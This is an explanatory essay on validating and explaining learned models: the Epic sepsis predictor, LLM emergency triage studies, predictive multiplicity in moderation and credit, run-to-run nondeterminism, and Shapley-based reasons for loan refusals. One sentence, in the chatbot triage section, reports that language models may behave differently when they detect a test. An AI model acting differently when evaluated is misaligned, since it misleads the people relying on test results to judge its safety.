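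The same article explains why the figures differ so much. Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded alerts that came after clinicians had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Testing on more held-out data with Epic's labels would not have revealed the problem.

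Later work at Michigan examined how the model's accuracy depended on when it made its predictions. According to HealthITAnalytics, the model identified high-risk patients correctly 87% of the time when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to about 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests that the model was detecting doctors' own suspicions of sepsis. Antibiotics were among its inputs. Anyone reading a hand-coded rule that warned doctors about sepsis after they had ordered antibiotics would have seen the problem. With a learned model, testers have to cut off each patient's record at the last moment when an alert would still be useful, and score the model on the data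 before that point.

### Later patients and other hospitals

Testing a model on records from a later period is stricter than testing it on a random share of old records, because the later records reflect changes since training. A lender can train on older loans and test on newer ones, but if "default" means falling 90 days behind within two years, the newest loans with known outcomes are already two years old. Hospitals learn within days whether a patient had sepsis, so they can test on much more recent cases.

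Epic released a second version of its model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of boosted trees that each hospital trains on its own patients, with a standard clinical definition of sepsis as the label. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it at four US health systems on 227,091 visits made after the model was introduced. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

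| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of those it flagged had sepsis. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the new version still had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. Based on published results for older scoring rules, Wong and colleagues consider the new version better than several of them, including the rule that gives a warning when two of four signs are abnormal.

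The alert levels show why each hospital needs its own test. If Michigan had copied Emory's level of 37, it would have missed many patients whom the model catches at 14. The last row is a further limitation. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before there was a usable score. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, which is about 42% of all sepsis cases.

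Results also depend on what counts as one case. Half of Michigan's patients received 93 or more scores during their stay. Counting each patient once, 13% of those flagged developed sepsis later in the visit. If each high score counts separately and is correct only when sepsis begins within four hours, about 2% are correct, and staff would have to check 69 alerts to find one patient with sepsis. The first percentage is relevant to a hospital deciding whom to put on a watch list, and the second to a nurse deciding whether to go to a bedside now.

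This study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics for them, so it could not count sepsis that nobody treated. Alerts may also have prompted some of those orders and made the model look more accurate, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the model was introduced. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

### Small groups need large samples

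A low average failure rate over all patients can hide a high failure rate in a small group. If 1% of patients belong to some group, a sample of 30,000 with no failures contains about 300 of them. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1 in 10,000 for all patients but 1 in 100 for the group.

Wong and colleagues checked the sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no group for which it did disproportionately well or badly after they adjusted for how common sepsis was. Some groups had few cases, such as the 30 Asian patients with sepsis among MetroHealth's 103,818 visits. If the model caught 18 of those 30, or 60%, the true rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 78%.

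In the ChatGPT Health study, the system underestimated urgency in 17.0% of responses about Black patients and 14.3% of those about White patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data were compatible with anything from a rate 8 percentage points lower for Black patients to one 14 points higher. A hospital that needs to rule out a difference of five points should work out the sample size it needs for each group before testing, and collect more cases from small groups if necessary.

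### Changing one detail at a time

In a *behavioural test*, the tester changes one detail of a case and checks whether the model's answer changes or stays the same, as it should. These tests can check the same kinds of property as the proofs for credit models, for example that recorded sex must not affect a decision. In triage, where nobody can prove such a property, the test estimates how often the model violates it. The tester only needs to know how the two answers should be related, not the correct answer to either case, and so can generate thousands of pairs with little effort.

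The ChatGPT Health test was built this way. The 16 versions of each case combined two options for each of four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether something such as cost made it hard to see a doctor. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect. Friends or family playing down the symptoms had a significant effect in borderline cases, where doctors considered two levels of urgency acceptable. Recommendations shifted in 32 of 240 responses when the symptoms were played down and in 8 of 240 when they were not. Thirty of the 32 stayed within the range that doctors accepted, so most of the shifts suggest instability more than outright error.

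A worse result concerned a 27-year-old who had thought about taking an overdose. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results. Normal laboratory results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, and a rule that displayed the banner whenever someone mentioned suicide would have passed this test.

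Sometimes a change to the input should move the answer in a known direction. Adding reassuring test results to a minor complaint should make it look less urgent, and ChatGPT Health did respond this way. It overestimated the urgency of 95% of non-urgent cases described by symptoms alone and 34% of those with test results. Adding worrying results to an emergency should make it look more urgent, but the system underestimated urgency in 15 of 32 responses without results and 18 of 32 with them. This difference is in the wrong direction but could easily be due to chance.

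A model can pass behavioural tests and still be inaccurate. A program that told everyone to see a doctor within two days would pass any test of whether race, sex or a friend's opinion changed its advice, even though that advice would be wrong for some patients. The tests also cover only the details that someone thought to change.

### Coverage of neurons

Some researchers have tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks. *Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's units whose activity exceeds a chosen level in at least one test. Mohseni and colleagues list it among the techniques developed because complete testing isn't feasible for inputs such as images and video. Pei and colleagues introduced the measure in 2017 and used it to guide a search for unusual inputs, which found thousands of wrong answers from networks for driving, image recognition and other tasks.

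That showed the search was useful, but not that high coverage means a network is well tested. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test images to increase neuron coverage. The sets with higher coverage exposed fewer faults, and their images were less natural. A likely reason is that nobody specifies what a unit should do. Someone wrote the condition for each branch in the loan program, so a test can show whether the program handles that condition correctly. But a unit in a network contributes to many decisions, and activating it once doesn't show whether those decisions are right. Neuron coverage also gives no estimate of the failure rate, so a hospital can't use it in place of a sample of patients.

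### Learned triage against nurses and guidelines

The strongest results for learned triage come from models trained on hospital records. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a two-month comparison at seven New York hospitals. Over 500 triage nurses and a model trained on more than a million earlier visits predicted which patients would be admitted, which is only a stand-in for urgency, across nearly 50,000 visits. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the model was right 85.4% of the time and the nurses 81.6%. The model identified 70.8% of the patients who were later admitted, compared with 64.8% for the nurses, and combining the nurses' predictions with the model's did not improve on the model alone.

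A study of actual use, summarised by iatroX, supports the same conclusion. It covered 174,648 visits at three sites before and after staff began using a learned triage aid. The share of critical-care patients whom triage identified rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, and the median time from arrival to a care area fell from 12 minutes to 8. Other changes over the same period could have contributed to both improvements.

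*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.874 from four studies of adults in which models predicted critical illness or deterioration. In the four studies that allowed direct comparison, the learned models' AUCs were 0.065 to 0.120 higher than those of conventional triage. Few of the models had been tested at other sites, and few studies reported whether predicted risks matched the rates observed in patients. A higher AUC doesn't show that fewer patients will be missed, because that depends on the risk threshold for an alert. Under assumptions about this threshold and the frequency of illness, Ashour and colleagues project 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits.

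Language models can also work from a written triage guideline. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, built a system around DeepSeek-V3. For each patient, it looks up relevant sections of Hong Kong's five-level guideline and similar cases from a library of 3,000 past visits, then weighs the two. On 236 real visits, it gave the same level as a panel of senior nurses 80% of the time, against 54% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. When the researchers grouped the five levels into three bands, the system rated 3 patients too low and 30 too high, compared with 4 and 68 for DeepSeek-V3 alone, so the guideline and past cases mainly reduced false alarms.

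The researchers also checked what later happened to the patients, which is a better test than agreement with nurses. Of 130 who turned out to be seriously ill, the system had identified 124 (95.4%) and the nurses who triaged them 117 (90.0%). The system did better, though the difference is seven patients at one hospital. The library dated from 2024 and the test patients from 2023, so the study doesn't show how the system would do on patients who arrive after its library was compiled.

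General-purpose language models without such support did worse in a much larger test. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, and compared their urgency ratings with those of the doctors on duty. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best model, DeepSeek v3.1, scored 0.467 and the worst, GPT-5 Instant, 0.176. On average, each model rated patients as more urgent than the doctors did. But GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom doctors admitted.

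These scores leave out answers that the researchers couldn't use, such as referrals to a clinic that doesn't exist, which made up between 2.1% and 9.6% of the total. DeepSeek, the top scorer, had the most. An emergency department would have to count each one as a failure or have a nurse deal with it. On the other hand, the reference was usually one doctor's decision, so some disagreements may have been the doctor's mistake. Choosing the sicker of two patients avoids having to draw lines between levels, but it isn't easy either. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, chose correctly 73% of the time using notes from 228,104 children's visits.

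### How often chatbots miss an emergency

ChatGPT Health underestimated emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), but all 64 came from only four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 underestimates.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four descriptions to six other leading models. The models underestimated urgency in 17% of responses under the original instructions, which required them to choose one of four lettered levels. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, but was 21% when they used the rewritten cases and required a letter.

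All the free-text misses counted as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", the level just below "go to the emergency department now". Many of those answers advised the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a glucose or ketone reading was high. The scale has no level for that advice. A doctor who reviewed some of the answers considered most of them safe and disagreed with the original researchers' view that the asthma case needed the emergency department. Part of the measured failure therefore reflects disagreement about the specification. The letter format isn't reliably safer. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency level in 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer freely.

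Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that a rate based on four cases can triple when only the wording and answer format change. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they haven't shown that its failures were harmless. Language models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The researchers recommend letting a model request information and receive answers prepared in advance before anyone scores its advice.

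*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 study of breathing problems, used 50 high-risk responses from each model. The table lists its results with the others, counting only emergencies or seriously ill patients.

| Test | System | Cases that count | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* | ChatGPT Health | 64 responses, 4 descriptions | 52% |
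| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six models, original format | 48 responses, same 4 descriptions | 17% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six models, free text | 48 responses, same 4 descriptions | 50% |
| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* | ChatGPT-5.5 | 50 responses | 8% |
| Same study | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 responses | 16% |
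| Same study | Grok 4.1 | 50 responses | 22% |
| Wong and Wong | DeepSeek-V3 with guideline and past cases | 130 patients | 4.6% |
| Same study | Triage nurses | 130 patients | 10.0% |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the cases differ in difficulty and only the last two rows come from real patients. The samples are also small. ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is 4 responses out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. None of these tests comes close to showing that a system misses no more than 1 emergency in 1,000, which would require testing it on about 3,000 emergencies without a miss.

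A model's stated confidence doesn't identify the dangerous answers. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested the chatbots on 112 written cases and found 23 emergencies rated too low. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23, but also in 95.6% of all answers that included a confidence rating. A clinic that sent only low-confidence answers to a nurse would have caught none of the 23.

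Error rates in ordinary general practice can be lower, but they vary widely. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review, found that tools underestimated the urgency of 2% to 17.2% of cases, a range partly due to differences in how the studies defined the error. No study reported serious harm. In one study, reviewers examined 21 critical assessments and found that none had compromised a patient's safety. With only 21 cases, however, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe assessments is still 13%.

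## Checking that like cases get like decisions

A model with an acceptable error rate can still decide some cases by chance. Under the four-line loan policy, two applicants with the same score, debts and payment record always got the same answer, and a loan officer could point to the rule behind it.

Learned models can fail to treat like cases alike in three ways. Retraining on the same data with a different *random seed*, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices, can produce a model that decides some cases differently. Rewording the case or the instructions can change a language model's decision even if the meaning stays the same. A language model can also give different answers when run twice on exactly the same text.

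A lender with an ordinary credit model mainly has to check how the training seed affects decisions, because the finished formula always gives the same inputs the same score. If a platform gives a language model its policy as a prompt, it has to check whether decisions change with wording or between repeated runs. It also has to check the effect of the seed if it trains the model further on its own data.

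### Three models with the same accuracy

*Predictive multiplicity* occurs when equally accurate models decide the same case differently. Marx, Calmon and Ustun introduced the term in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019). Its simplest measure is the share of cases on which at least two of these models disagree.

Suppose a lender trains three models that differ only in their seed, and tests them on ten past borrowers.

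| Borrower | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 5 to 10 | Right | Right | Right |

Each model is right about eight of the ten borrowers, so the lender has no reason based on accuracy to prefer one. The models disagree about borrowers 2, 3 and 4, or 30% of the cases. Borrower 1 isn't counted as a disagreement because all three models make the same mistake.

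Any two of these models disagree about only two borrowers, so their *pairwise disagreement* is 20%. A fourth model that was wrong about borrowers 1 and 5 would raise the share of contested cases to 40% but leave pairwise disagreement at 20%. The share of contested cases therefore means little unless we know how many models the researchers compared. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes a stricter count, which includes a case only if the conflict among the models reaches a chosen level.

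Researchers also have to decide what "equally accurate" means, and they usually accept every model within a small margin of the best one. Marx and colleagues used a margin of 1% on data about violent reoffending and found that 72.9% of African-Americans received conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white people.

### Thirty-five versions of one moderation model

*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurement in content moderation. The researchers trained the same language model 40 times to detect toxic posts, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. They discarded five versions that did measurably worse than a widely used public model and kept 35.

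The 35 versions made conflicting decisions on 34.2% of the posts in four public collections. In a second experiment, 16 versions of another model made conflicting decisions on 23.9% of posts. Disagreement between pairs of versions was much lower, at 8.3% in the first experiment and 6.9% in the second.

Gomez and colleagues overstate the 34% when they liken it to court cases that a judge decides by flipping a coin. Their two figures for the first model imply that, on a typical contested post, about five versions disagreed with the other thirty. They also chose collections that are difficult for software. The public model was right on 83% of the posts in one collection but only 58% to 68% in the other three, and ordinary traffic presumably contains many more easy posts.

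The versions disagreed most about sentences that had also divided human annotators, but they sometimes disagreed about sentences that every annotator had labelled the same way. Training had therefore added inconsistency that wasn't in the human labels. The rate of conflicting decisions also varied by the group attacked. With the first model, about 35% of anti-LGBTQ posts received conflicting decisions, compared with about 30% of posts attacking women or men.

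These models are small and old by current standards, and later measurements on other tasks vary widely. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,500 networks to read medical images for *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025). They trained 50 for each combination of image type and network design, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports up to about 50% in some tests, but usually under 20% for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes.

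Higher accuracy lowers the limit on how often models can disagree. If two models are each wrong about 5% of yes-or-no cases, they can disagree about at most about 10%. When Lockfisch and colleagues switched to a network nearly four times as large, accuracy on breast ultrasound rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On blood cells and X-rays, accuracy and agreement barely changed.

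Changing only the random seed probably underestimates how often models disagree. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) compared models of job applicants and found more disagreement when the inputs and training settings also varied. Development teams make all of these choices, often without strong reasons.

### Nine credit datasets

Credit scorers knew about this problem before it had a name. *Comment*, a 2006 response to an article by the statistician David Hand, admits that nobody could defend every choice in a scoring model as the only correct one. Scorers therefore tend to avoid methods whose results vary sharply when those choices change.

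*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) examined nine public credit datasets of 1,000 to about 250,000 records each. Software trained up to 20 models per dataset, including boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. On each dataset, at least 45% of the models, and sometimes all of them, performed close enough to the best one to count as alternatives. The margin was generous, since a model with an AUC of 0.76 would qualify if the best had 0.80.

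Cavus tested whether *calibration* makes such models agree more. Calibration adjusts a finished model's estimates to match observed frequencies, so that about 5% of the people rated at 5% do default. It reduced disagreement when the original estimates were systematically too high or too low. When the estimates were already accurate, calibration could fit chance patterns in the records used for the adjustment, and disagreement increased. Cavus also found that the models disagreed more about people with the rarer outcome, which in lending is usually default.

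Calibration wouldn't settle the case of the applicant with a score of 612, because the lender has no outcomes below 620 to calibrate against.

### The same policy in different words

Palla and colleagues tested how much the wording of a moderation policy matters. Moderators at a large music platform helped them label 2,115 playlist requests that users had typed as either acceptable or in breach of one policy, such as those on hate or self-harm. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, classify the requests under several versions of the same policies, and averaged five runs for each version.

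A version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and a wordy one was the least. Two others, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, were 78.90% and 78.97% accurate. That difference amounts to one or two requests out of 2,115 and could easily be chance (p = 0.631), yet the two versions led to different decisions on some requests.

The paper doesn't report how many requests the two versions decided differently, and the number can't be calculated from accuracy alone. Each version was wrong about 21% of the time, so the two could have disagreed on almost no requests or on as many as 42%. A platform that compared only average accuracy would have concluded that the edit changed nothing.

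Larger models were less sensitive to wording, but it still affected their results. One of the most capable models in the experiment was about five percentage points more accurate on hate with a version written for human annotators than with the bulleted version, although its overall averages for the two were nearly equal. Palla and colleagues recommend testing a range of plausible wordings and reporting how much the results vary.

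A model's decision can also depend on how the case is worded. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared models on school mathematics problems and other questions, using many equivalent versions of each. Models with nearly the same accuracy differed in how reliably they handled the rewordings. On some questions, a model passed the standard version but failed most of the equivalents, so its success on the usual test was mostly luck.

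### The same text, run twice

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of one. Software normally picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so answers vary by design. A setting called *temperature* controls the randomness. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token. The same text should then always produce the same answer, but it often doesn't.

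A major cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101.

A server running a large language model processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. This can slightly change how the results are rounded. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the output may then differ. A borderline post could therefore stay up or come down depending on how busy the server was.

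In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, all of which began with the same 102 tokens. The team then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the number of requests, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

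A platform that runs its own copy of a model can use this fix if it also keeps the hardware and software the same. A platform that uses a commercial service usually can't control how the provider groups requests, but it can store its first decision on a post and reuse it whenever someone uploads an identical post. If the service provides the probabilities behind a verdict, the platform can also send near-ties to a person.

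Exact repeatability doesn't make a model reliable, because the model may still decide two paraphrases of the same post differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested repeated runs and close variants together. Its 544 questions come in families of four and are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and all the variants in a family.

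Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions were also unusually hard for models, because Kelly and colleagues built them from ones that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A text-only moderation system might do better. But a platform whose model scored 97% on a single run will still get less than 97% consistency.

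### Voting, abstaining and asking a person

The easiest remedy is to fix one version of the model and record its seed, settings and instructions. This makes a credit model's scores repeatable but doesn't justify them. A lender that happened to train model A refuses borrower 2, whom models B and C would have approved. Black, Raghavan and Barocas call this a "crisis of justifiability", and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) illustrates it with a lending example. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that US credit law requires lenders to justify a refusal, which is harder when an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

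An *ensemble* combines several models, for instance by majority vote. Voting makes decisions more consistent in mildly contested cases but leaves the closest cases nearly as arbitrary as before. If each new version of a model has a 14% chance of going against the usual decision, a majority of 35 versions will almost never do so. If the chance is 45%, a new set of 35 versions would reverse the decision more than a quarter of the time.

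For those, the ensemble can abstain. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how contested each case is by the chance that two randomly chosen models agree on it:

SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

SC stands for self-consistency, B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers voting each way. The experiment used 101 models trained on random resamples of a US dataset about reoffending. With that many models, a unanimous vote gives an SC of 1 and a split of 50 to 51 gives 0.495. Nearly a quarter of the people had an SC of about 0.5, so their predictions were close to a coin toss. About half were below 0.7, which corresponds to a split of roughly 83 to 18. An ensemble that declined to decide the least consistent cases was more accurate on the rest.

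Models can agree and still be wrong. Borrower 1 in the example would pass any filter based on agreement. Most accurate models of the pneumonia data would presumably have predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 networks got wrong.

Having people review contested cases is expensive if there are many of them. At the rate Gomez and colleagues found, a platform that reviewed every post that 35 model versions did not all classify the same way would need people to check about a third of its posts. To review fewer, it would have to require more disagreement before sending a post to a person, and accept some arbitrary decisions among the posts that no one reviewed.

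Human reviewers disagree too, and they are likely to disagree most about the cases they receive this way. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects evidence from exam marking. In one study, 28 graders using the same marking scheme showed almost no agreement, and individual graders were inconsistent when they re-marked the same work. In a British medical examination, the strictness of the examiner changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

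Models can be more consistent than people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared nine language models with people on survey questions. On one set of questions, people gave the same answer to a paraphrased question about 85% of the time, while eight of the models did so every time. When personality questions were repeated word for word, people gave the same answer about 73% of the time, and the models ranged from 54% to 99%. Answering opinion surveys is a different task from moderation, but the results show that models should not be judged as if people were perfectly consistent.

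A human reviewer can look for a missing fact and give a reason that someone else can challenge, which a vote among models can't do. Human quirks also vary between reviewers, whereas a platform with a single model applies the same arbitrary choice to everybody.

### Choosing among equally good models

When several models are about equally accurate, the developer can choose among them on other grounds. The lender might look for the one that refuses the fewest creditworthy people in the worst-treated group. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, a company can almost certainly find a model that is about as accurate as its first one and discriminates less. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a model picked at random from the accurate ones may discriminate much more than the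 least discriminatory of them.

How much a search reduces disparity depends on the data. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) trained 10,000 models for each method it tested. Searching among them reduced the measured disparity between groups by up to 0.045 on Adult, a standard income dataset, but by no more than 0.014 on a German credit dataset, where one search slightly increased it. The lender should also confirm any improvement on fresh records, because the model that looks fairest out of 10,000 may look that way partly by chance.

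Retraining costs money, so a developer needs a stopping rule. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes training another model only while the expected reduction in disparity is worth more than the cost of training it.

The lender can use the same freedom to choose a simpler model. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists simple yet accurate models among the possible benefits of having many good models to choose from. The additive models for pneumonia were an example. If the lender finds a simple model among its equally accurate candidates, it can tell borrower 2 why it uses that one, which it couldn't do if the choice had depended on a random seed.

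## Giving accurate reasons for individual decisions

A lender that has chosen a model still has to explain each refusal to the applicant. With hand-coded rules, the reason is the rule that caused the refusal. The applicant with a score of 612 was refused because the minimum was 620.

Even this reason can be incomplete. If the same applicant had also spent 50% of income on debt payments, the program would have stopped at the credit score before reaching the debt rule. The applicant might spend a year raising the score and then be refused again over debt. According to FinRegLab, a US notice must include any factor that required an automatic refusal under the lender's policy, so the program should run every check before it reports a reason. "Your credit score is too low" is also not specific enough. The lender has to find out what lowered the score, which in this case was a short credit history.

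### Points lost on a scorecard

The reasons for a scorecard's decision come from comparing the applicant's points on each item with a benchmark, because no single rule determines the outcome. Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 140.

| | Applicant's points | Maximum | Average of those who narrowly passed | Lost against maximum | Lost against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year credit history | 15 | 70 | 33 | 55 | 18 |
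| 80% of available credit in use | 35 | 75 | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| One missed payment | 30 | 60 | 52 | 30 | 22 |
| Debt payments at 20% of income | 60 | 65 | 57 | 5 | −3 |
| Total | 140 | 270 | 202 | 130 | 62 |

The short credit history is the main reason for the refusal when the applicant is compared with the maximum score. It drops to third when the comparison is with people who narrowly passed, because most of them don't have long histories either. The arithmetic is exact in both cases, but only the second comparison shows what separates the applicant from people who got the loan.

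US guidance describes two benchmarks: the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark, and the average for all applicants. It also accepts other methods that give similar results. FinRegLab reports that some lenders use the maximum instead, because it stays the same when they move the pass mark. Notices seldom give more than four or five reasons, so on a scorecard with a dozen items the choice of benchmark can determine whether a reason appears.

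Logistic regression works the same way, because each input's weight applies whatever else is in the file.

### Facts that matter only in combination

More complex models lose this property. Suppose a model gives these chances of default, and the lender accepts anything under 5%.

| | No missed payment | One missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Light card use | 2% | 3% |
| Heavy card use | 4% | 9% |

An applicant with heavy card use and one missed payment has a predicted risk of 9%, seven percentage points above someone with neither. If we add the missed payment first, it accounts for one point and heavy use for the other six. If we add heavy use first, it accounts for two points and the missed payment for five. The main reason therefore depends on the order in which we add the facts, and nothing in the model favours either order. Four of the seven points arise only when both facts are present.

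Asking what would have changed the decision doesn't produce a ranking either. Without the missed payment the applicant would have been at 4%, and with light card use at 3%, so either change would have led to approval.

### Reasons borrowed from a simpler model

One early workaround was to build a second, simpler model, usually a regression, that imitates the complex one, and to take the reasons from the simpler model. Such a *proxy model* can misstate the reasons for an individual decision. In the example, if most applicants use their cards lightly, a regression fitted to all of them will estimate that a missed payment adds about one point. The heavy user's explanation will then treat the missed payment as minor, although it added five points in the real model.

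In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, a 2021 conference paper from the credit bureau Equifax, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues compared a neural network with a logistic regression that used the same 30 inputs. Both models predicted whether a person would fall at least 120 days behind on a loan within two years. Among people the network scored at 400, the regression's scores ranged from 348 to 563.

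The network and the regression gave different top four reasons for 95% of consumers. For one consumer, the network's main reason was the number of debts in collection, while the regression's was heavy use of bank cards, which wasn't among the network's top four. Someone who acted on the regression's main reason could pay down the cards and see little improvement in the score that lenders use.

The 95% figure should be discounted somewhat, partly because it includes people who got the same reasons in a different order. Some mismatches also come partly from how the reasons were labeled. For another consumer, the two lists shared no reason, but one named the number of 30-day delinquencies and the other the number of accounts 30 days delinquent. Equifax also describes its regression as estimating the chance of default. A proxy fitted to the network's own scores might have matched them more closely.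 Equifax also sells the kind of network that did well.

FinRegLab's April 2026 framework nevertheless reaches the same conclusion. It states that proxy methods can't accurately measure the importance of individual variables and "should not be used for generating adverse action notices". Many of the banks that helped develop it explain their models with other tools and have no stake in Equifax's product, so the framework's agreement is some evidence that the conclusion is right.

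LIME, a more refined proxy, imitates the model only for cases similar to one applicant's. It generates artificial cases, gives more weight to those most like the applicant, and fits a simple model to them. This helps with the heavy card user, because the most similar applicants are mostly heavy users too. But someone has to define what counts as similar, and the reasons can change considerably with that definition or with the number of artificial cases. FinRegLab reports that the use of LIME has declined.

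### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

Lenders have increasingly turned to *Shapley values*, which work on the real model. The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way of dividing what a group of players earns together. Here the players are the inputs, and what they divide is the gap between the applicant's result and a baseline. Start with the baseline's values, switch the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and note how far each switch moves the result. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

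φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is the set of inputs already switched when input i's turn comes, and v is the model's result at that stage. The example has only two orders. The missed payment adds one point in the first order and five in the second, so its share is the average, three. Heavy use adds six points in the first and two in the second, so its share is four. The shares add up to the full seven points.

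This is the only method of division that meets these conditions: the shares add up to the total, an input that never changes the result gets nothing, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, and the shares for two models added together are the sums of the separate ones. The conditions are sensible, but they are a convention for dividing the four shared points, and the model itself doesn't contain that division.

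The baseline matters just as much. Suppose the lender compares our applicant with someone who uses cards heavily but has never missed a payment, and is therefore at 4%. Both people are heavy users, so card use accounts for none of the gap and the missed payment accounts for all five points. The main reason has switched without any change to the model or the applicant.

The baseline is usually a group, and the software averages over its members. By default, many versions of the popular SHAP software use a random sample of the people in the development data. According to FinRegLab, many lenders replace this with a sample of approved applicants, because the notice is supposed to explain a refusal. Others keep the whole pool of applicants. A reviewer should ask which group the lender used and whether it chose that group deliberately.

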